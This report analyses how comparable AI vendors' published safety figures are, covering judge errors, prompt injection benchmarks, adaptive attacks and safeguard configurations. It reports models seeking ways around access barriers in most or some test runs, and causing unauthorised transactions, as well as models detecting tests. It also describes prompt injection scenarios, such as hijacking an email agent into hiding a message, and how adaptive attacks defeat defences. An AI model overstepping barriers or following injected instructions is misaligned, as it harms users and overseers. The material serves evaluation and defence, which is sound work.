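A judge that mistakes more of one model's safe responses for harmful ones can make that model look much less safe than an equally secure one. Suppose that 10% of attacks on each of two models succeed, and that the judge recognises 90% of these successes on both. On the first model, the judge also counts 2% of failed attacks as successes, so the expected measured rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.02 × 90%, or 10.8%. The second model often refuses at length and describes the danger, and the judge mistakes 10% of its safe responses for harmful ones. Its expected measured rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%.

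False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are in many vendors' tests. If the true rate is 0.5%, a judge that detects 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures will report a rate of about 2.4%, and about four in five of the successes it counts will be false. The problem is worse when a single success is enough to count a scenario as broken. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of failures has an 87% chance of reporting at least one false success in 200 failed attempts, so with that many attempts per scenario it would report most scenarios as broken even if none were. Tests in which a program checks for a definite outcome are less prone to this error.

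Even when the same judge scores both models, their attack success rates may not be comparable, because the judge's errors can differ from one model to the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half the attacks on each model succeed and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The judge reports a 46% success rate for one model, where it misses successful attacks more often than it counts failed ones as successes, and 60% for the other, where the reverse is true.

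They also cite a real case in which Andriushchenko and colleagues used two judges to score one jailbreak on two of Anthropic's commercial models. The attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a judge built on ChatGPT. A buyer would therefore have concluded that Haiku was more resistant to the jailbreak from the first judge's scores, and that Sonnet was from the second's.

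Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested the effect of the judge more systematically. They ran one attack on Llama 2 and Llama 3 and gave the same 1,040 responses to eight judges that earlier studies had used. The reported rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and found rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference small enough to be chance. Six of the eight judges also gave the two models rates within a percentage point of each other. Of the other two, one gave Llama 2 the higher rate, 4.4% against 1.9%, although that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The other, OpenAI's moderation tool, gave Llama 3 the higher rate, 7.7% against 3.5%, partly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

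Judges sometimes disagree because they use different definitions of a successful attack, not because one has made an error. Some count any response that does not contain a refusal, while others count only responses that could plausibly cause harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and 5 developed their own. The attack success rate also depends on the score at which a response counts as a success. When one AI judge rated responses from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only the 5s gave 1.3%.

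Two judges can score the same attack very differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into less common languages. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0%, while an AI judge that also considered whether the answer was specific and convincing gave it 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

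### Requests that were not harmful

A test with poorly chosen requests is unreliable even if its judge makes no mistakes. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, 10 in each of 16 categories. Without any jailbreak, one version of Llama 2 complied with 31% of them overall, and Vicuna, another open-weight model, complied with 52%. In some categories, the rate reached 80% to 94%.

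Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One in the adult content category asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. For the political activities category, Chu and colleagues had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading. They compared the category's 10 requests with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering 1 of them would clearly have broken the policy, 7 were borderline and 2 were clearly acceptable. Several asked only whether the model was able to do something forbidden, and did not ask it to do so.

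OpenAI found the same kind of flaw in its own results. The GPT-5.5 card gives the model a score of 0.868 for avoiding hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. The company investigated and traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its policies allow such translations. This explanation was in a footnote, and a reader who missed it would have thought the newer model was more willing to produce hate speech.

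The choice of requests also determines whether a buyer can compare a model's failure rates across types of harm. If the requests about hate speech are subtle and the requests about crime are blunt, a higher failure rate for hate speech may reflect the difficulty of the requests more than the model's behavior. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such comparisons when the requests in each category reflect what users actually ask. The rates then show which kind of failure is more common in ordinary use.

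### Scores that run in opposite directions

The scale alone can mislead readers. OpenAI's connectors score fell from 0.998 to 0.963, which looks like a decline of about 3.5%. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, more than an eighteenfold increase.

Large differences between models are easy to miss when robustness scores are near 1. Scores of 0.999 and 0.990 look almost the same, but attacks succeed ten times as often against the model with the lower score. A buyer who has both robustness scores and attack success rates should convert the robustness scores into attack success rates before looking at the differences. This puts the figures on the same scale, but it does not make the underlying tests comparable.

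### What has to match

Before using two rates to rank two systems, a buyer should check that they match on:

- the unit (attempts, requests or scenarios) and the direction of the scale;
- the number of attempts, and whether the attacker could learn from earlier ones;
- the attacker's goals, and how the tester chose them;
- the strength of the attacker, and what it knew about each system;
- the definition of success, and the judge's error rates on each system's responses;
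- the configuration, including which safeguards were on.

The two tests must estimate the same quantity, but they do not have to be identical in every detail. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic language in a system for Canada, where English and French are both official languages. The tester needs one definition of toxic language but different test material for each language.

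Matching on one item does not make two rates comparable. In August 2026, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, its own automated attacker, to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI defined the rate as successful attacks divided by all queries to the model under attack. This is an attempt-level rate, like Anthropic's 0.56% for coding, and both companies used an automated attacker that can refine its methods. But GPT-Red and Anthropic's Shade are different attackers working on different scenarios, so buyers cannot use the rates to rank the two companies' models.

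### What a rate can show without a rival to compare it with

A rate that fails this checklist can still be used to compare models on the same test. Anthropic ran the same tests on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 and published the results together. With thinking on and no added safeguards, the attempt-level rate fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding and from 7.14% to 0.54% in computer use. This is good evidence of progress against those attacks, but weaker evidence of progress against attacks in general, because Shade had practised the coding scenarios on earlier models before it was used on Opus 5.

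A trend is reliable only if the test has stayed the same, and successive cards may not show whether it has. In the GPT-5.6 card, published in July, OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 1.000 on the connectors test instead of 0.963, which erased the apparent decline from GPT-5.4. Other scores fell, including GPT-5.5's result in simulated conversations about mental health, which went from 0.981 in its own April card to 0.820 in the July card.

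OpenAI retests updated versions of its older models, and it also changes its policies, graders and datasets over time. It warns against directly comparing scores in the new card's table of challenging prompts with scores from elsewhere. Even a single table may mix old and new measurements. In both the connectors and mental health results, the scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were the same in July as in April, to three decimal places, which suggests that OpenAI may have retested only GPT-5.5. If so, the July table's scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could come from different versions of the test.

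Comparisons are more reliable when only one thing changes. When Anthropic added a safeguard that screens what Opus 5 reads, successful coding attacks fell from 0.56% of attempts to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios fell from 13 to 4. The model, scenarios and number of attempts were the same, so the safeguard probably explains most of the improvement. A buyer can also use such a test to choose between one vendor's models. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 29.7% of attempts on Mythos 5 and 0.93% on Sonnet 5, so the more capable model was much easier to hijack.

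A successful attack is informative even without a reliable rate. Shade broke 13 coding scenarios when Opus 5 had no added safeguards. A company planning to run the model without them would have reason to limit what its agent can do, whatever figure a competitor publishes.

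## Does using the same benchmark make vendors' results comparable?

Two vendors that run the same benchmark report the same unit over the same number of attempts, but their results for the same model may still disagree. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a prompt injection benchmark made by Gray Swan. Anthropic's Opus 5 card of July 2026 reports that attacks on Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, gives a figure of 27.0%.

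### How a public competition supplied the attacks

Gray Swan collects the attacks through a public contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the first contest, in which 464 people competed over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes. Several companies helped to shape this test of their own models. Anthropic proposed the contest, Gray Swan ran it, Meta helped develop the scenarios, and OpenAI commented on the paper. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation advised on scenarios and scoring.

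The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 for tool use, 15 for coding and 8 for computer use. In each, a user gives an agent an ordinary task, and the attacker controls one piece of the material the agent reads. One scenario closely resembles the email agent's situation. The user asks for urgent messages. The attacker has sent a marketing email and wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

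In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and then hid this from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action and an AI model scored the reply. Requiring both conditions makes the success rate lower than in a test that counts every hijacking. The company with the email agent would care about both hidden and disclosed attacks, since a leaked message does damage even if the agent mentions it afterwards.

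Attackers succeeded against all 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Gray Swan hid the models' names from participants and asked vendors to switch off any filters they normally run in their APIs, so these are raw rates. Conditions still varied. Most models ran without extended thinking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others ran with it. Participants chose which models to attack, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real use.

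### Turning the contest into a benchmark

A contest is expensive to repeat for every new model, so Gray Swan made a benchmark from some of the successful attacks. It took up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them against the 13 original models and two others. These attacks are fixed, so the benchmark doesn't test models against attackers who adapt, as the contest did.

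Attack success rates were much higher in the replay because every attack on the list had already worked against at least one model. They ranged from 2.5% for Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but in the replay Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier were both weaker.

The results depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark includes. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Opus 4.5, but those 44 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1% of the time. Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate would therefore be 1% on a benchmark built entirely from the Qwen attacks and at least 44% on one built entirely from the Opus attacks.

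For the version in the Opus 5 card, Gray Swan ran a new round with 28 new scenarios. The benchmark contains 1,130 of the resulting attacks, chosen because they worked on many different models, so every model's attack success rate is probably higher than it would be on a random sample of the successful attacks.

### Why one model has two results

The table compares what the two companies disclosed about their tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

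| | Anthropic's Opus 5 card | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 24 July 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Success rate within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| Number of attacks | 1,130 | 1,810 |
| Contest rounds | First quarter of 2026 | First quarter and April 2026 |
| Scenarios | 28 | Not stated |
| Choice of attacks | Those that worked on many models | "Curated", with no rule given |
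| Access to Sol | Public endpoint | Not stated |
| Safeguards on Sol | Possibly on | Not stated |
| Version of Sol | Publicly available version | Possibly a later version |
| Extended thinking | On | Not stated |

Differences in the attacks alone could explain the gap. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 used 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, so both companies probably drew on the same two rounds. If so, OpenAI's version had about nine scenarios that Anthropic's July version lacked. OpenAI averages its results across scenarios. If Anthropic did the same, and Sol's average on the original 28 scenarios stayed at 20.0%, an average of about 49% on the nine new ones would bring the overall figure to 27.0%. An average that high is possible, and Gray Swan may also have added stronger attacks to the old scenarios.

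The small number of scenarios makes such a shift more likely. An average of 20% over 28 scenarios can have a standard error of up to about 7.6 percentage points, depending on how much the scenarios differ in difficulty. A different but equally reasonable set of scenarios could therefore change the result by as much as the two cards' results differ.

Safeguards could also explain the gap, or make it smaller than it would otherwise be. Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public endpoints, which "may or may not include additional safeguards". If OpenAI's filters blocked some attacks in July and were off in September, Sol would look worse in the later test even with the same attacks. If the filters were off in July and on in September, the newer attacks must be more effective than the gap suggests.

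OpenAI may have retested a later version of Sol, and Sol may also have done a different amount of reasoning before acting.

The cards show that the attack lists differed, but not how much of the seven-point gap came from the attacks, the safeguards or the model. OpenAI could narrow this down by rerunning the July attacks on Sol with its September configuration. A result near 20% would suggest that the new attacks caused the gap, and one near 27% would suggest that the configuration or the model did.

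### Which comparisons the benchmark supports

The disagreement over Sol matters because buyers will want to compare newer models. OpenAI's card puts GPT-6 Astra at 8.5% within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's July card puts Opus 5 at 2.0%. Those figures come from different lists of attacks, so they do not show that Astra is four times as easy to hijack.

A buyer can't safely use Sol's results to convert Opus 5's result from the smaller list to the larger one. Sol's result on the larger list was 1.35 times its result on the smaller one, and applying that ratio would turn Opus 5's 2.0% into 2.7%. This assumes that the new attacks raise every model's result by the same proportion. The first contest gives good reason to doubt that, since some attacks worked often on weak models and almost never on strong ones, while others worked on nearly every model.

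Comparisons within one card are better. Anthropic, for example, ran every model in its July comparison on the same 1,130 attacks. The attacks succeeded 16.5% of the time against the best model from another company, more than eight times the rate for Opus 5. The Claude models ran without added safeguards, so any difference in safeguards would have favoured their competitors. This is fairly strong evidence that Opus 5 resisted these attacks better than the other companies' models.

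Access to the attacks could have created a different imbalance. After the first contest, Gray Swan gave the participating labs the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, to help them improve. Labs can train their next models on attacks like these, which companies outside the partnership would not have. If Gray Swan still does this, its partners have an advantage on the benchmark. But OpenAI is also a partner, so that advantage would not by itself explain why Opus 5 did so much better than Sol.

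Small differences in the ranking mean little. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are two forms of the same underlying model, yet The Decoder reported that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time on Mythos 5 and 2.8% on Fable 5. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by only 0.6 points.

People who repeat the ranking can leave out its qualifications. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted Anthropic's results at length in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), but the passage he quoted did not include Anthropic's warning that competitors' endpoints might have safeguards.

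OpenAI's comparison of its own two models may also be mismatched. The version of Astra that scored 8.5% was a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", and the card does not specify whether Sol had equivalent safeguards. Some of the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% may therefore come from safeguards rather than a more resistant model.

OpenAI's internal test shows a larger improvement from Sol to Astra than Gray Swan's benchmark does. The success rate of indirect injections from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of 18, while the attack success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark fell by a factor of about three. Part of the difference arises because the internal test counts single queries and the Gray Swan figure covers 15 attempts. Training could explain some of the rest, since OpenAI used a similar automated attacker to train Astra.

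### Models that helped to supply the attacks

Anthropic warns that in its July comparison, the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a target in the contest that supplied the attacks. People adjusted their attacks until they worked on it, and some of those successful attacks may have gone into the benchmark. A model that was not in the contest faces only attacks that people developed against other models, so the benchmark tends to make it look stronger than the models that were.

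Figures from the first contest suggest the size of this bias. When Gray Swan replayed the 2,679 attacks on Opus 4.5, about 67 succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues report that at least half of the attacks that had originally beaten the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model. For Opus 4.5, that means at least 22 of the 44 attacks that had originally beaten it, so about a third or more of its 67 failures came from attacks that people had tailored to it. Without those 44 attacks, its attack success rate would fall from 2.5% to 1.7% or less.

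The same bias can exaggerate progress, because older models are more likely to have been in the contest. A new model may look better than its predecessor partly because nobody has had a chance to attack it yet. Testers could reduce the problem by scoring each model without the attacks developed against it. Gray Swan kept those attacks in for the first replay so that every model would face the same list.

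### Benchmarks that become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models do so well that it can no longer distinguish between them. Prompt injection benchmarks have saturated quickly. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that by April 2026 the attack success rate against Claude Mythos Preview on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark was close to zero, even after 100 attempts.

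Anthropic announced in its Sonnet 5 card of 30 June 2026 that it was retiring ART because its models had been at or near the top score for several releases. In September, OpenAI dropped its Connectors test and a test of search and function calls for the same reason. The 0.963 in VentureBeat's June comparison came from Connectors. A buyer who built a spreadsheet from that article would have found three months later that both companies had dropped the prompt injection tests that most closely matched an email agent.

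Keeping a saturated test would preserve the trend but reveal little about new models. Gray Swan instead refreshes its benchmark, and said after the first contest that it would try to do so every quarter. New attacks keep the test difficult, but "the Gray Swan benchmark" then refers to a different list of attacks from one card to the next. A buyer needs to know which contest rounds the attacks came from and how many there were, as well as the benchmark's name.

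Vendors can keep some continuity by testing older models on each new list. When Anthropic replaced ART, it reported 5.5% within 15 attempts for Opus 4.8 on the new list, alongside the 2.0% for Opus 5.

### Why fixed lists overstate safety

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how far a fixed list of attacks can understate an attacker's chances. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks that adapt to the target. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

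The automated attacks all worked in a loop, proposing inputs, testing them on the system and using the most successful ones to produce the next batch. One attacker was a language model trained on this feedback, and another mutated its best attempts in a process modelled on evolution. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, use extra instructions to keep a model focused on the user's request. Attacks from the fixed list in AgentDojo, the public benchmark that Meta used for LlamaFirewall, succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the evolving attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third defence, Meta SecAlign, which trains the model to resist injection, the evolving attack raised the success rate from 2% to 96%.

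The same team defeated PromptGuard, the classifier in LlamaFirewall, more than 90% of the time. They tested PromptGuard without LlamaFirewall's second component, so their result does not replace Meta's figure of 1.75% for the two together. But the result gives buyers a strong reason to treat 1.75% as the success rate of old attacks, not an estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

The experiment favoured the attackers in some ways. They had large computing budgets and could see several classifiers' confidence scores for whether an input was malicious. Most real attackers have less information and less computing power. The 12 defences were also mostly add-ons or modified open-weight models, so a rate of 90% does not apply to current commercial products. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

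Anthropic cites this work in its Opus 5 card as a reason not to rely on fixed lists. For the company with the email agent, a fixed list shows whether a model still has known weaknesses. An adaptive test is better evidence of what could happen if someone studied the company's agent and kept trying to attack it.

### Why adaptive tests are harder to compare

The case for static tests is that every model faces the same attacks. An adaptive attacker behaves differently against each model, so a lower success rate may mean that the model is stronger or that the attacker did worse by chance. Nasr and colleagues accept that adaptive tests are harder to run and warn that their own results are not necessarily comparable across the 12 defences.

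The choice of attacker can greatly change the result. OpenAI built a replica of the Gray Swan arena and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios it had not been trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, and human participants in 13%. The gap also weakens the claim by Dziemian and colleagues that their contest gave an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to a single injection. The human participants had more information than a real attacker, but they were far from the strongest possible attackers.

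Human attackers sometimes do better than software. When Nasr and colleagues tested a selected set of scenarios and defences, the evolving attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. So no single type of attacker can serve as the standard.

One solution would be to standardise the attacker, so that the same software, with the same training and number of attempts, attacks every vendor's model. This would be fairer than letting each vendor use its own attacker, but the training could still favour some vendors. If Gray Swan trained Shade mostly on Claude models, for example, Shade might be better at attacking Claude than at attacking other models. The attacker would also need regular updates, and results from before and after an update would not be comparable, just as they aren't when a new list of attacks is introduced.

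A live contest with hidden model names avoids some of these problems, because the attackers adapt and cannot deliberately favour a vendor. But the effort they devote to each model varies, and a contest takes weeks to organise. Adaptive tests are more realistic than fixed lists, which underestimate determined attackers, but fixed lists allow fairer rankings. Buyers therefore need both kinds of result, preferably with every candidate model in the same test.

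### When two developers tested each other

Developers can also create a common basis for comparison by testing each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in the summer of 2025 and published their findings that August. Anthropic ran its own tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI ran its own on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some safeguards around its models that could have interfered with the other's tests.

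The exchange produced results that neither company's own documents would have shown. OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when these conflicted with a user's request, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. A buyer looking only at the number of mistakes would have missed how often the Claude models declined to answer.

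A company testing a competitor's models has less incentive to choose flattering tests than the competitor does. But it has an incentive to look for weaknesses, and its tests may suit its own models because it knows them better. The two companies did not present the exercise as an exact comparison. They concentrated on jailbreaks, honesty and misconduct by the models, so their results provide little evidence about malicious instructions in an agent's inbox.

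## Does a published figure describe the system the buyer will run?

When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, each company first relaxed some of the safeguards on its own models, so the results described configurations that most customers never use. An attack success rate describes the configuration tested, but vendors publish it under the model's name, so a buyer can easily assume it applies to every use of the model.

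### One model, six browser results

Anthropic has published six attempt-level results for Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser, all from the same set of 129 web environments.

| Configuration of Opus 4.8 | Thinking on | Thinking off | Who runs something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 31.5% | 17.8% | API customers who build their own browser tool |
| Safeguards reported in May 2026 | 0.5% | 0.0% | Users of Anthropic's browser products at that time |
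| Auto mode, reported in July 2026 | 0.08% | 0.08% | Users of those products who have auto mode on |

Auto mode combines two protections, and an attack has to get past both. Probes, small detectors trained on the model's internal activity, flag content that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. A classifier then checks the actions the model is about to take and blocks dangerous ones.

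The highest rate in the table is about 400 times the lowest nonzero rate, but no user of Claude Cowork, one of the products in question, is exposed to that highest rate. Anthropic says that Cowork always runs with at least the probes, and that the company switched them off only to measure the model by itself.

The differences among the safeguarded results are much less certain. Each rate covers 1,290 attempts, so 0.08% is a single success. With thinking on, attacks broke five environments in May and one in July, a gap small enough to be chance. With thinking off, the newer safeguards let one attack through and the older ones none, too small a difference to favor the older ones. Even if no attack succeeds in 129 environments, attacks could still work in about 2% of similar environments.

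Thinking has no consistent effect on how easily a model is hijacked. It made Opus 4.8 easier to hijack in a browser but harder to hijack in coding, where Anthropic measured injection rates of 7.03% with thinking and 17.44% without. Opus 5 was slightly more resistant in the browser with thinking on. Buyers can often also choose how much a model thinks. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends low effort on Opus 4.7 for high-volume work where cost matters. The Opus 4.8 card gives injection rates only for thinking on and thinking off, so a buyer who lowers the effort to save money has no published rate for that setting.

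The benefit of safeguards also varies by where the model is used. With thinking on, the May 2026 safeguards cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 by 98% in the browser, 70% in coding and 28% in computer use. A buyer who knew only the browser result would expect far too much from the same vendor's safeguards on a desktop agent.

### What an API customer receives

In June, VentureBeat advised buyers to confirm in writing which number applies to their integration. The advice is sound, but VentureBeat's claim that the API lacks the safeguards in Anthropic's browser products is too broad.

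Anthropic had already explained in May that prompt injection classifiers run automatically, at no extra cost, when an API customer uses its official computer use tool. Customers who defined their own screenshot and click tools did not get the classifiers, and Anthropic invited them to register interest. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for a newer tool that lets a model operate a customer's browser, describes the same arrangement. Classifiers scan the page text and screenshots that the browser returns. If they find a likely injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user.

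According to Anthropic, the Claude in Chrome extension uses a second classifier to check every action before it runs, and the system blocks suspicious actions or pauses them for the user's approval. The security guidance for the API tools describes only scanning incoming content, so an API customer should not expect the 0.08% that Anthropic measured with both layers.

None of the six results exactly matches the setup of a customer who uses the official API tools, because the raw rates leave out the scanning and the product rates come from a different application with its own instructions. For a customer who built their own browser tool, the closest match is the raw rate for the thinking setting they use, on or off.

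The company with the email agent would probably connect the model to the mailbox through its own tool, without a browser, and Anthropic's documentation describes the scanning only for the browser and computer use tools. Unless Anthropic confirms that the scanning also covers the company's tool, the company should plan using raw rates. It can start from Anthropic's tool-use results, which are published only in raw form.

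The API classifiers also wouldn't suit every email agent. Anthropic lets customers opt out because the protection "isn't ideal" where no human is in the loop. An agent that drafts replies for an employee can ask that employee about a strange instruction, which isn't possible if the agent works through the inbox unattended overnight.

If the company's staff used Claude in Chrome to handle webmail instead, the product figures would be more relevant. They would still depend on the settings, since users can turn off automatic approval and approve each action themselves.

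### Instructions that change a model's conduct

The same gap between API and product appears in tests that don't involve attackers. Fable 5.1 scored 60% (± 14 points) on multi-turn self-harm tests through the API and 94% (± 7) on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat application. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, which probably comes from the safety instructions in the application's system prompt.

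In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had "largely dealt with" the problems it found. A company that builds its own chatbot on the API does not get those updates. The claude.ai prompt is public, so the company could copy the relevant instructions, but it would then have to test them alongside its own.

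A system prompt does not always make such a difference. In multi-turn tests on election misuse, Opus 5 responded appropriately 91% of the time both through the API and on claude.ai. Sonnet 5 scored 91% through the API and 87% on claude.ai, a difference within the margin of error. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the 34-point gain on self-harm applies to other subjects.

When an agent acts on a user's behalf, its instructions can greatly affect how often it causes harm. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated workplace tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which sets out when an agent must ask the user before it acts. Sol produced misaligned outcomes in 18.8% of tests without the policy and 8.0% with it. Such tests check for harm like unauthorised transactions or lost data. If a company wrote its own instructions for Sol and left out the policy, it could expect more than twice as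 many bad outcomes as the 8.0% figure suggests, provided its tasks resembled OpenAI's.

The configuration can change from test to test even within one card. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks without its production safeguards, but ran its tests for users under 18 with age-related protections on. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 refused malicious coding requests with the system prompt of its coding product, Claude Code, and without the additional safeguards that may be present in use. It ran a test of social bias with no system prompt and thinking off. A buyer therefore has to check the conditions of each result it plans to use.

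Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so they can behave differently in a test than in use. Anthropic found in May 2026 that Opus 4.8 very consistently rated records of real internal use as more realistic than records of most tests. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, its behaviour changed only moderately.

### Why buyers need results with and without safeguards

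*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies should report safety results both before and after applying mitigations, the measures that make a model safer. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, published the paper, which concerns dangerous capabilities such as help with chemical weapons.

A model may give no dangerous help because its safeguards work or because it lacks the necessary knowledge. A test of the finished system cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the reason is missing knowledge, a more knowledgeable successor with the same safeguards might be unsafe. Testing only the model without safeguards shows what it could do, but not whether the safeguards would stop it. However, if an attacker defeats the safeguards, or steals the model and retrains it, the result without safeguards is the better guide to the harm that could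 follow.

Bowen and colleagues found that most companies reported only half of this. OpenAI had published results from before and after mitigations for its o1 model, but had not yet published a card for Deep Research, a newer product. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused, but did not define them clearly or report results after mitigations. Google's results for Gemini 1.5 covered only the finished model. Meta said only in general terms that it had found no meaningful help for malicious actors in Llama 3.1. Alibaba gave basic results after mitigations for Qwen 2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

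They then tried the two-part approach on four models. To measure knowledge, they used chemistry questions relevant to weapons but mild enough not to set off safety filters. To measure safeguards, they turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
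| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 looked equally dangerous when tested only for knowledge. A test of compliance alone showed little difference between o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 had far more knowledge and would be more dangerous if its safeguards failed.

Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment is a demonstration, not a safety assessment. They had no access to models without mitigations, so they estimated knowledge from the released versions. Their cut-offs for concern, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, were arbitrary. The models are long out of date, and so is the survey of what companies report. Anthropic, for example, now publishes prompt injection rates with and without safeguards for several surfaces.

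Those pairs of rates support the argument better than the original experiment does. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded about 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, but none succeeded against either model with auto mode on. A buyer who saw only the safeguarded results would think the two models equally resistant. That would do little harm to someone using Anthropic's browser products, but a company connecting one of the models to its own browser tool would face very different risks depending on which it chose.

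OpenAI sometimes publishes results only for a model running without its system-level controls. In one set of simulated workplace tasks, models met a barrier such as an access error or a content restriction. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI thinks many of the controls it left out of this test would plausibly have stopped the model. That may be right, but without a second result with the controls on, a buyer cannot tell whether they would reduce the 19% to 15% or to almost nothing.

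Vendors have reasons to withhold some results. Detailed findings about what an unprotected model knows could help people who intend harm, and a high raw rate looks bad when competitors publish none. Bowen and colleagues propose a compromise for dangerous capabilities, in which a company would at least disclose whether a model had crossed preset thresholds and would give government institutes secure access to the version without mitigations. Raw prompt injection rates are easier to publish, since no one can learn how to carry out the attack from a percentage.

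A buyer who asks for results "before mitigations" should specify which mitigations. Bowen and colleagues mean a model without its safety measures, including the training that makes it refuse. Anthropic's raw injection rates come from the fully trained model with only the added safeguards removed. Safety training can make a very large difference. In a simulated political influence campaign, a version of Opus 5 with reduced safety training earned median scores of 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 in two scenarios, while the model that customers receive refused both tasks. Only tests of the fully trained model describe something a customer could run, unless the customer retrains an open-weight model.

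### Buying through a reseller or inside another product

Many companies buy access to a model from a cloud provider instead of from its developer. The model may have the same name in both places, but the tools around it can differ. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, the current version of that tool is available only on Anthropic's own API and Google Cloud, while Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry offer only earlier test versions. The browser use tool is also available only on Anthropic's API and Google Cloud.

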